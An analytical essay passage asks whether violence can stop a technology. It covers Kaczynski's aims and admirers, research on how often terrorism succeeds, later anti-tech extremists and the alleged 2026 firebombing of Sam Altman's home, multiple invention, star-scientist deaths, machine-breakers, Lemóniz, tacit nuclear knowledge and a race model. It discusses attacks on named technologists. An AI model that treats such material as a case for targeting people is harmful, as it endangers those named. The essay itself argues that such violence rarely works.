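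Fleming rejects both accounts. He accepts that Kaczynski suffered from mental illness, since Kaczynski sought help for depression, anxiety and insomnia several times between 1988 and 1993. But Fleming finds little evidence of psychosis or delusions. He cites the legal scholar Michael Mello, who corresponded with Kaczynski at length and concluded that he was "a chillingly sane bomber". Fleming also read the rest of the journal entry, in which Kaczynski wrote that he wanted revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment", and on communists and others who threatened freedom, but would have to settle for a little. Kaczynski predicted that people would deny that he acted out of hatred for what was happening to freedom, and wrote that they would be wrong.

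Fleming concludes that Kaczynski wanted revenge for political reasons, and that the two motives are compatible. Psychology may help explain why he became violent, but it does not explain why he attacked scientists and executives instead of people he held personal grudges against. Kaczynski wrote in his journal in 1985 that nobody takes great risks for a social cause without some powerful personal motive.

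This is convincing as an answer to the prosecutors, but it doesn't settle whether Kaczynski had a plan, because a man can take revenge on an institution he hates without believing that the revenge will change it. That seems to have been his position in 1971. The evidence of a strategy comes later and mostly concerns his attempts to spread his ideas. He wrote to environmental groups in the hope of finding allies, drafted advice for activists, and finally demanded publication. By 1995 he was also describing the bombs as a way to get attention, writing in the manifesto that "we've had to kill people" to put the message before the public with some chance of making a lasting impression.

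He may have come to believe this, or he may have found a use for killings that he had first wanted for their own sake. Even with his papers, it is hard to tell which. Barnett doubts that Kaczynski, who disliked collective action and always worked alone, meant to lead a large movement, and thinks it more plausible that he hoped to stir up people who already agreed with him. No surviving evidence suggests that he expected the bombs alone to halt technology.

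### Where the strategy stopped

In the manifesto, Kaczynski argues that revolutionaries should increase the stresses within society until the industrial system breaks down or becomes weak enough to overthrow, and spread an ideology opposed to technology so that people will be ready to act on it when that happens. He did not think he needed a majority. He wanted "a small core of deeply committed people", with everyone else merely aware that the new ideology existed. To succeed, he had to get attention, win converts, organize them into a movement, and wait for or bring about a crisis that the movement could turn into a collapse.

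The bombings did get Kaczynski attention. He wrote that a publisher would probably have rejected his manifesto if he had never done anything violent, and *The Washington Post* surely would not have printed it for an unknown recluse. The text has since been translated into more than a dozen languages. But this was his only success, and it also ended the campaign, because his brother recognized him from the manifesto.

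Kaczynski was much less successful in finding converts, though he had been looking for them since the 1970s. Fleming found that Kaczynski corresponded with the environmental group Friends of the Earth, hoping to meet members who shared his views on technology, even though he thought the group did no good. Later he turned to Earth First!, a radical group that sabotaged logging operations. In an essay called "Suggestions for Earth First!ers from FC", he told its members to "get out of the woods" and attack the structures that keep the system running. He wanted at least half of their journal to cover subjects such as genetic engineering and computers. Eventually he gave up, and in his 2016 book he told his followers to keep their identity separate from that of radical environmentalists.

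The people Kaczynski was courting mostly refused to kill. Fleming cites a study by Michael Loadenthal of 11,562 illegal incidents associated with the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010. Only four were fatal attacks, and three of those were Kaczynski's. In the fourth, an animal rights activist murdered the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, apparently for unrelated reasons. Barnett suggests that the manifesto may have been a catalyst for later acts by American environmental extremists. Some of them may well have admired it, but even the Earth Liberation Front, notorious for firebombing businesses, had a rule against hurting people.

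Kaczynski found more sympathy among green anarchists, who want to abolish industrial civilisation along with every form of domination. The anarchist writer John Zerzan became one of his closest confidants. But Zerzan objected to the bombs because they could easily kill children or mail carriers, and other anarchists thought Kaczynski's plan for a revolution led by a small elite was authoritarian. Kaczynski broke with them mainly because they also cared about racism, sexism and animal rights, which he considered distractions from the fight against technology. He later called it "a big, big mistake" to have described himself as an anarchist.

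Some of Kaczynski's most enthusiastic admirers were on the far right, whose aims he rejected. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik plagiarised the manifesto in 2011, and the man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 copied its criticism of the left. ICCT describes neo-Nazi networks on Telegram that treat Kaczynski as a saint and share his writings. From prison he declared himself an adversary of "eco-fascists", who want to protect nature for the sake of the white race, and argued that an anti-technology movement should encourage racial and cultural mixing. His readers took what suited them, often his contempt for the left or his example of violence.

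Kaczynski's strategy won attention but did not produce a movement. A few small groups want to abolish modern technology, but not all of them through violence. The Lowy Institute's *When technology becomes the target of political violence* mentions one, called Anti-Tech Revolution like his 2016 book, that advocates dismantling the technological system by legal and non-violent means.

The remaining steps of Kaczynski's plan were never properly tested. Personal computers and then the web spread through American life while he was sending bombs, and there is no sign that he added noticeably to the stresses on American society. He could reply that he always expected economic and environmental troubles to cause most of those stresses. But his plan also needed organised revolutionaries who were ready to exploit the crisis, and he had not found them.

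### How often political violence works

Kaczynski was a single, unusual case, so it helps to look at how other violent campaigns have done. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, the political scientist Max Abrahms (2006) studied all 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He identified 42 aims from standard descriptions of the groups and rated the outcome of each as a total, partial or limited success or as no success.

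Abrahms's scoring rules favoured the groups. He counted partial successes as successes, credited terrorism even where a peace process might have helped, and ignored any backlash. Even so, the groups achieved only three of their 42 aims, or 7 percent. Adding the limited successes raises this to 17 percent. For comparison, he cites an authoritative study that found a 34 percent success rate for economic sanctions, which scholars consider a weak instrument.

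Groups that wanted territory, or wanted a foreign army to leave it, succeeded in three cases out of eight. Groups that wanted to transform a country's political system or destroy its society succeeded in none of 22. The choice of victims mattered even more than the aim. All the successes went to groups, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, that mostly attacked military and diplomatic targets. Groups that mostly attacked civilians never achieved their aims, even modest ones.

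Abrahms explains this with a theory from social psychology that people infer someone's aims from the effects of his actions. When a group kills civilians, the public concludes that it wants to destroy their society, whatever it actually demands, and governments see no point in making concessions. That conclusion would have been correct about Kaczynski, who did want to destroy industrial society and said so at length. Coercion was also hopeless because his demand, unlike most, could not be met. A government can withdraw its troops from a territory, but no government could have dismantled modern industry, even if it had wanted to.

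Abrahms used the official list to avoid picking famous victories, but the list may make terrorism look less effective than it is. All 28 groups were still active in 2001, so the sample leaves out any group that had already won and disbanded, along with those that had lost and disappeared. Groups may also attack civilians because they are too weak to fight an army, and that weakness could explain why they fail. Abrahms answers a similar objection by arguing that if such groups are too weak to coerce a state, this only confirms that they are unlikely to succeed.

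Other scholars had judged terrorism more effective. Robert Pape reported that about half of the suicide bombing campaigns between 1980 and 2003 were followed by significant changes in policy. Abrahms objects that ten of Pape's eleven campaigns targeted the same three countries, and that Pape counted minor gains such as the release of a prisoner. The dispute is largely about whether a tactical concession should count as a victory. It matters little in Kaczynski's case, because he won a tactical concession when the newspapers printed his manifesto but never came near his main aim. Abrahms leaves international attention out of his measure because he studies terrorism's effect on the target country, though he notes that few scholars doubt that terrorism often attracts such attention.

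Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared violent and nonviolent campaigns, using 323 from between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or liberate a territory. Chenoweth analysed nearly 160 variables, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019). Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent, as Common Dreams (2008) reported, which contradicted Chenoweth's expectations. Chenoweth and Stephan's main explanation is that far more people will join a campaign that does not ask them to kill or risk being killed in combat.

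One common objection is that people may take up arms mostly where a government has crushed every peaceful protest, so the violent campaigns faced harder opponents from the start. Another is that many campaigns mix marches with riots or armed attacks, which makes them hard to classify. These objections cast doubt on how much of the gap is due to nonviolence itself. They do little to help Kaczynski's case, because the violent campaigns in the data were organised struggles with many participants, and about three in four still failed. None of the 323 campaigns tried to stop a technology, so the figures do not show that peaceful protest would work for that purpose either.

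### Later attacks on technology

Individualists Tending toward the Wild, a Mexican group known as ITS from its Spanish name, was at first the group that followed Kaczynski most closely. It appeared in 2011 and took much of its early language from him. In August that year it injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City, as part of a campaign against nanotechnology. It later dropped his hope of a revolution and attacked in the name of wild nature without claiming this would change anything, which was close to the position Kaczynski had written down in 1971.

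*Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025) calls this current eco-extremism. Its followers want revenge on technology and on "hypercivilised" people, and advocate indiscriminate violence. Lubrano finds hostility to technology in two other extremist currents. Insurrectionary anarchists see technology as a tool of elites who are building a "prison-society", and mostly attack infrastructure, research centres and companies while avoiding deaths. Eco-fascists believe technology weakens the tie between a people and its land, and in practice they have killed members of ethnic minorities.

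The three currents agree that technology is one huge machine, that nature and humanity need defending against it, that an apocalypse is near, and that individuals or small cells should hasten the collapse without waiting for leaders. Lubrano thinks this overlap could let groups that are normally enemies reinforce one another. But he describes them as a fringe movement that ordinary intelligence and police work can contain, and warns that an excessive response would support their story about an oppressive system. Despite this overlap, they disagree about whom the machine oppresses, which makes them unlikely to build the disciplined organisation that Kaczynski had in mind.

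Sabotage has interrupted production more than murder has. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* cites the Volcano Group in Germany, which sabotaged a Tesla factory because it regarded Elon Musk as a "techno-fascist". The March 2024 attack cut off the factory's electricity and stopped production for about a week, after which Tesla resumed making the same cars.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

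In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and set fire to an outside gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Authorities allege that less than an hour after the attack he went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down (Associated Press, 2026). Prosecutors say he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of executives at AI companies. He had written that AI was a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction", according to court filings described in *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (Associated Press, 2026).

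If the allegations are true, his concern was closer to Bill Joy's than to Kaczynski's. Kaczynski wanted to end industrial society because he thought it destroyed freedom, while the writings in the court filings are about one technology that might kill everyone. A government could in principle stop AI development without abolishing industry. Attacking an executive would not necessarily bring this about, and OpenAI has continued to release new models since.

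Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, which carry sentences of 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges over an unregistered firearm and the destruction of property with explosives. His public defender, Diamond Ward, has said he was in an acute mental health crisis. She called the case "a property crime at best" because nobody was hurt, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

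On 8 July, the court heard that the defendant has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which can allow a defendant to receive treatment instead of a trial. The defence was not seeking diversion at that point. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The uncertainty about his state of mind is a reason not to treat the attack as a considered strategy for stopping AI.

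Police have since arrested an Italian Instagram influencer on suspicion of plotting attacks inspired by Kaczynski, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*.

Researchers have begun to ask why AI in particular might provoke violence. *Beyond Misuse*, an article on AI and political violence, points to an "accountability gap": when an automated system contributes to a decision that makes someone lose a job or a benefit, it may be unclear which person is responsible. This might help to explain why a few famous executives, whom everyone associates with the technology, attract so much anger. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports a suspicion that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can also make people desperate. Kaczynski similarly turned to revolution because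 he had concluded that no lawful means could stop technology, and executives who tell the public that nobody can stop AI are supplying the same premise.

GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a survey of American adults in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence". This does not show that the fear causes the support, because someone who distrusts institutions in general might well report both. Very few people who say in a survey that violence can be justified ever commit any, so the finding is a poor guide to the number of future attacks.

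Support for political violence in the United States also appears to have fallen around the time of these events. Researchers at UC Davis have surveyed Americans on the subject since 2022, and the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* lists a preprint reporting a decrease in mid-2026. Garen Wintemute, who directs the centres, argues that promoting violence "may exact a political cost". Among opponents of AI, much of the political harm could fall on lawful groups such as Pause AI, which need the support of voters who would never excuse a firebombing.

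## Why technologies survive the loss of inventors and machines

Kaczynski attacked researchers one at a time, in fields where many others were doing similar work. A more capable attacker would have faced the same problem, because most important technologies have several groups working towards them at once. Destroying machines is also unlikely to work while people still know how to build them. Societies have nevertheless lost technologies, mostly after people stopped practising the skills involved.

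### Inventions with several inventors

Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone in February 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray. Sociologists use the term multiple discovery for cases in which several people independently make the same invention or finding at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases from 1420 to 1901, drawn from scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks (Kelly, 2010). Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed the idea of an electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it does not depend on any single inventor.

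In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that a discovery made only once needs explaining (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He had 261 examples of multiple discovery, and he noticed that scholars had been rediscovering the idea itself since the early nineteenth century. Merton (1963) remarked that both Marxists and anti-Marxists had pointed it out. He also cited Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. The hypothesis is hard to test because people have little reason to repeat a discovery once it is public.

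Critics have long disputed which inventions count as the same. Two people may reach an idea by different routes and describe it in different words, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Charles Parsons and Gustaf de Laval both built steam turbines in the 1880s, but of different types. Julius Lilienfeld patented something like a transistor in 1926, though he almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time. Some inventions also may not have been independent. Thomas Hancock developed his process for vulcanising rubber after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's, and might not have done so without it.

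These objections matter a great deal in deciding who deserves credit, but some matter less to whether a technology can be halted. A government trying to keep steam turbines out of its power stations would have had to stop both Parsons and de Laval, even though their machines differed. Lilienfeld's patent and Hancock's rubber are stronger objections, because neither shows that a second inventor was ready to take over.

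A list of examples also cannot show how often multiple discovery happens. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that tried to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 percent said it had already happened to their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 percent. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their models in a shared databank before publication, so researchers can see who was working on what. Separate teams had solved the same protein in 2.9 percent of cases.

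Clancy calculates that if an idea's author drops it and the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. Most ideas are therefore much more likely to be lost than Merton supposed. But important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the databank had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within 20 years falls to 12 percent.

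The writer Brian Potter came to a similar view in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* He took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for rival inventors. In 105 cases, someone else had made a serious attempt or at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. In 72 of these, more than one attempt succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. Potter had to make many judgement calls about independence, and his sample contains only inventions that turned out to matter. It is therefore a poor guide to invention in general, but a fairly good one here, because campaigns to halt a technology target inventions that matter.

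### How much one team matters

A simple model shows when losing an inventor should make a difference. Suppose *n* teams are trying to build something, and each independently has a probability *p* of succeeding by a certain date. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Removing one team lowers that chance by *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that this team would have succeeded and all the others would have failed.

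The table uses *p* = 30 percent. In the last column, *p* is each team's chance of success in any one year, and the figures show the resulting increase in the average wait for a first success.

| Teams at work | Chance that someone succeeds | Chance after losing one team | Added wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.2% | 96.0% | About 5 days |
| 5 | 83.2% | 76.0% | About 6 weeks |
| 2 | 51.0% | 30.0% | About 16 months |
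| 1 | 30.0% | 0% | Nobody is left to succeed |

The lost team is equally good in every row, and only the number of other teams changes. Stopping one of ten teams has almost no effect on the chance of success, while stopping one of two nearly halves it. The damage from an attack therefore depends more on how concentrated the work is than on how gifted any individual is.

Real teams are not independent. They read one another's papers, so losing one may slow the rest, but they also hire one another's staff, so the survivors may absorb most of what the lost team knew. A shared supplier matters more than either. If all ten teams buy an essential part from one factory, closing that factory stops all ten, which is why people who want to limit AI focus so heavily on the few makers of advanced chips. An attack might also change the number of teams, either by frightening some away or by persuading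 a government that the technology is worth a larger budget.

Some fields do have only one or two teams. Clancy cites work by George Borjas and Kirk Doran on mathematics during the Cold War, when American and Soviet mathematicians had little contact. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed branches of mathematics that Americans barely worked on. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and found that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems. Without Kolmogorov, the West might have waited a long time for some of these results. But an attacker would have had to know in advance which obscure subject would become important.

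### When leading scientists die

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, an economics paper by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), examined what happens to a field when it loses an important scientist. It identified 452 eminent life scientists in the United States who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It used the wording and keywords of published papers to define 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, then compared each with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

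After a star scientist died, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent, and within five years this increase had made up for the whole decline. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and relied less on the dead scientist's work. The number of their papers in the top 1 percent by citations rose by about 38 percent.

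The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths win because their opponents eventually die. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the stars. Azoulay and colleagues did not find that the stars had used their power over grants and journals to keep others out. In some tightly knit subfields, the star's surviving collaborators continued to discourage newcomers.

In a 2010 paper, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 star scientists who had died unexpectedly. They found that the output of the stars' collaborators, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The later study found that the rest of the field can more than compensate for this loss.

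Murdering a scientist could harm a field more than the deaths in this sample did. Nearly all of these scientists died of illness or other ordinary causes, and nobody was threatening their successors. An outsider who hesitates to challenge a living authority might hesitate far more to replace a murdered one. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to subjects such as particle physics, where a few enormous teams do most of the work. Life scientists work in many separate laboratories, which puts them near the top of the table above.

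Germany lost scientists on a much larger scale. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scholars who were Jewish or politically unwelcome, and during the war Allied bombers hit many university buildings. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) used these two events to compare how much scientists and facilities contributed to the output of science departments in Germany and Austria. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varied), and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last. The dismissal of star scientists did by far the most damage.

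This is compatible with the American results because Waldinger measured departments, while Azoulay and colleagues measured fields. A field can draw newcomers from anywhere, but a German department that had lost its best physicists could hardly replace them while the country was driving such people out. The dismissed scientists also kept working, which strengthened the science of Germany's enemies. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, wrote the 1940 memorandum that helped persuade the British government that an atomic bomb was feasible, and several other refugees worked on the bomb at Los Alamos.

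In a separate 2012 study, summarised by Clarivate, Waldinger found no drop in publications even among established scientists in the damaged departments who had lost their colleagues. Younger mathematicians suffered more because they had lost their teachers.

### Luddites and Captain Swing

The bombed universities recovered because the people who knew how to use the laboratories could rebuild them. Machine-breakers faced the same problem, though some had more modest aims than ending a technology.

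The Luddites were English textile workers who destroyed machinery between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. In Nottinghamshire they broke stocking frames, which knitters had used for about two centuries. They objected mainly to employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods and cut pay. The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, were closer to the popular image of the Luddite because they attacked new machines that did their job.

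Parliament responded in 1812 by making frame-breaking a capital offence. The government sent thousands of soldiers to the textile districts, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. Some mill owners may have put off buying machines while the attacks lasted, but the croppers still lost their trade. According to figures quoted by the historian E. P. Thompson, the number of machine-driven shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817, a period that includes all the years of Luddite violence.

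The farm labourers who rioted in 1830 may have done better. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had earned them up to half their winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-powered one ten times. The first riots broke out in Kent in August 1830, and more than 3,000 followed across 45 counties. The rioters sent farmers threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", another invented leader. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put down the riots, and the courts passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out only 19.

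Joel Mokyr and colleagues have argued that historians greatly exaggerate the role of fear of machines in both movements. To test this for the Swing riots, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located threshing machines using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and records from agricultural surveys. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of parishes with no known machine and in 26.1 percent of parishes with one.

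Those parishes might have differed in other ways, so Caprettini and Voth also used soil type to estimate the machines' effect. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay soil should therefore reduce the number of machines without otherwise affecting unrest, and parishes with more of it did have fewer riots. This method gives an estimate of more than six additional riots per additional machine, while a simpler comparison gives fewer than 0.4. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the gap to missing records, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had advertised one. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the machines were clearly one cause of the riots.

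The riots' effect on the spread of machines is harder to establish. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in their 1969 history *Captain Swing*, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale and that the labourers were the most successful machine-breakers of the century. A policy brief by Caprettini and Voth (2018) supported them, reporting that farmers in areas with riots later avoided several kinds of new machines. After 1830, but not before, patenting was also higher in parishes further from the violence. The abstract of their working paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, described a slowdown that lasted for decades, but the abstract and conclusions of the 2020 article do not mention it.

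The riots probably delayed threshing machines in some places, but it is less clear how much of the delay came from fear. Labourers had rioted where work was scarce and wages were low, and farmers in such places saved less by replacing them. Farmers also paid the local tax that supported the unemployed, so putting men out of work in winter could cost a farmer part of what his machine saved. They had less to lose by giving up their machines than the mill owners of Yorkshire did. The delay was temporary, and by the later nineteenth century machines had replaced hand threshing almost everywhere in England.

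### The Lemóniz nuclear plant

Violence came closest to defeating a modern technology at Lemóniz, on the Basque coast of Spain. The electricity company Iberduero began building two reactors there in 1972. ETA, the armed Basque separatist group, repeatedly attacked the project and killed five people who worked on it. The dead included the chief engineer, José María Ryan, kidnapped and murdered in 1981, and the project's director, Ángel Pascual, murdered in May 1982. Work stopped after Pascual's death, and the reactors never operated.

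The plant had other troubles. It stood close to Bilbao, where well over 100,000 people marched against it in 1977. Spanish demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had forecast, and the utilities had borrowed heavily to build reactors that the country no longer seemed to need. The Socialist party won the election of October 1982 and in 1984 imposed a moratorium on five unfinished reactors. Parliament made it permanent ten years later, and customers compensated the utilities through their electricity bills.

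Only two of the five reactors were at Lemóniz. Two were at Valdecaballeros, in the south-west, and one was at Trillo, east of Madrid. ETA had run no comparable campaign against either site, so something other than the killings must explain the moratorium. The same cause might have been enough to stop Lemóniz. Spain kept running the reactors it had already finished, so even the combined pressures did not end nuclear power there.

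ETA's attacks had some effect on Lemóniz. They raised the cost of the project, and Iberduero suspended work two years before the moratorium. Without the murders, one of the reactors might have been far enough along by 1984 for the government to let the company finish it. But the killings also divided the opposition. After Ryan's death, people in the Basque Country went on strike and marched against ETA, and nonviolent opponents of the plant had to explain that they did not support the violence. It is impossible to know how Lemóniz would have ended if ETA had left it alone. But ETA probably could not have stopped the plant without the marches, the debts and the change of government, because it attacked many other targets in Spain over the decades and very few of them closed for good.

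A project like Lemóniz is also unusually vulnerable to attack, because a nuclear plant stands in one place, takes a decade to build and earns nothing until it is complete. A threshing machine was much easier to replace, and there is no single target to attack when thousands of people share the same knowledge.

### Tacit knowledge and the bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that, contrary to a common view, people could in one sense uninvent nuclear weapons. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully put into words. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would teach a stranger to do it. Libraries can preserve explicit knowledge, but tacit knowledge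 survives only if its holders keep practising and train successors. A long enough pause in weapons design, perhaps two generations, could therefore destroy much of the tacit knowledge involved.

Their evidence came from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Physicists expected the design work to be simple once they had the nuclear material. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The technical staff of his laboratory at Los Alamos eventually grew to about 3,000, many of them engineers working on practical problems the physicists had not foreseen.

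Later programmes struggled even when they knew about the American design. The Soviet physicists had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and decided to copy it, but this still took them four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials questioned why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Britain had the further advantage of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet its copy took five years and differed noticeably from the original.

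These delays had other causes besides a shortage of skill. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by the war, and British officials in other departments were slow to release skilled staff. The first tests of every later nuclear state also seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie acknowledges in *Knowing Machines* is awkward for the theory. If tacit knowledge were as important as he and Spinardi believe, one would expect more failures among countries that had no contact with an earlier programme.

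Their interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories are more persuasive about how skill decays. In 1958 the United States stopped testing for three years. Some senior designers left during that time, and the younger ones came to trust their computer models more. When testing resumed, it showed that the models had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. This happened even though the laboratory was still open and well funded. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article, the two sociologists estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers.

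MacKenzie gives three reasons not to expect too much from this. Everyone now knows the bomb is possible, and governments that doubted this before 1945 invested heavily once they saw it work. Engineers can learn some of the relevant skills in civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons work. A state or group that would settle for a crude device might need much less experience than the established programmes had.

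"Uninvention" is therefore too strong a word. A country that had disarmed for fifty years could build the bomb again, but it would probably need several years and a large staff, and inspectors might notice. MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and can steady an unstable situation. Losing this knowledge would help preserve a disarmament agreement but would not lead states to make one, because the skills disappear only after people stop using them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with dismantling its institutions and changing what the weapons mean to people.

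### How a whole society can lose skills

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that a society can lose technologies simply because it has too few people. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had perhaps 4,000 inhabitants and one of the simplest toolkits anthropologists have recorded. Archaeologists had found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but stopped doing both several thousand years before European contact.

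In Henrich's model, everyone in a group of *N* learners tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, by an amount α that is larger for harder skills. The copies also vary, by an amount β, and occasionally a learner does better than the teacher. With more learners there is a greater chance that someone will. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

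Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*, and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the distribution Henrich chose. Skill grows if *N* is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines if it is smaller. For a skill with α eight times β, the threshold is about 1,700 learners. If α is nine times β, it rises to about 4,600. A population of 4,000 would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, although nobody had decided to give it up.

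Critics have attacked both the example and the model. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on their environment, and that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for Tasmania. The Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals and wallabies were better food for the effort. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that real learners often copy their parents instead of the best practitioner in the population, and that studies of hunter-gatherers do not consistently find more complex tools in larger groups. But Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies in 2010 and found that the larger ones, and those with more outside contact, had more kinds of fishing tools.

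The Tasmanian case remains unsettled, but the model can be useful even if it is wrong about Tasmania. Its *N* is the number of people learning a particular skill from one another, which can be tiny even in a country of hundreds of millions, as it was for American bomb designers. Written records and computer models help compensate for a small *N*, but they did not do so completely during the three years without tests.

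## Why rivals keep going, and when they stop

If a country lets its bomb designers retire without replacing them, a rival may keep training its own. Kaczynski based his theory of competition on this fear that whoever holds back will lose to whoever doesn't. The claim holds in only some contests, and a small model from game theory shows why.

### Two states and a dangerous technology

Suppose two states must each decide whether to halt or continue developing a dangerous technology. Let *B* be the benefit to a state of being ahead, and *L* the loss to a state that falls behind. Let *D* be the harm each suffers if either state continues, for example from an epidemic that starts in a laboratory and crosses borders. If both halt, each gets 0.

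A state that continues alone gets *B* − *D*, and the state that halted gets −*L* − *D*. If both continue, neither is ahead and each gets −*D*. The table gives one state's results when *B* and *L* are both 4.

| This state | Its rival | Result | If *D* = 3 | If *D* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continues | Halts | *B* − *D* | 1 | −2 |
| Halts | Continues | −*L* − *D* | −7 | −10 |
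| Continues | Continues | −*D* | −3 | −6 |

With the smaller harm, a state whose rival halts gets 1 by continuing and 0 by halting. If the rival continues, the state gets −3 by continuing and −7 by halting. Continuing is better in both cases, and the rival reasons the same way, so both continue and end up at −3 when they could have had 0 by halting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to halt means very little here, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

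When *D* is 6, a state that continues alone does itself more harm than good, with a payoff of −2, so it would rather halt if its rival halts. But if the rival continues, the state gets −10 by halting and −6 by continuing. This is an assurance game. Neither state wants to cheat, but either may continue because it fears the other will.

When the rival continues, the gap between halting and continuing is 4 in both columns, which is *L*. The size of *D* doesn't matter, because the harm comes either way. So a government that is sure its rival will never stop has no reason to halt, however frightening the evidence about the technology.

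Governments are rarely sure. Suppose the rival has promised to halt, but there is a probability *q* that it is secretly continuing. The average results are then:

- Halting: (1 − *q*) × 0 + *q*(−*L* − *D*) = −*qL* − *qD*
- Continuing: (1 − *q*)(*B* − *D*) + *q*(−*D*) = (1 − *q*)(*B* − *D*) − *qD*

The term −*qD* appears in both lines and cancels. Halting is better when −*qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)(*B* − *D*), which is the same as

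*qL* < (1 − *q*)(*D* − *B*)

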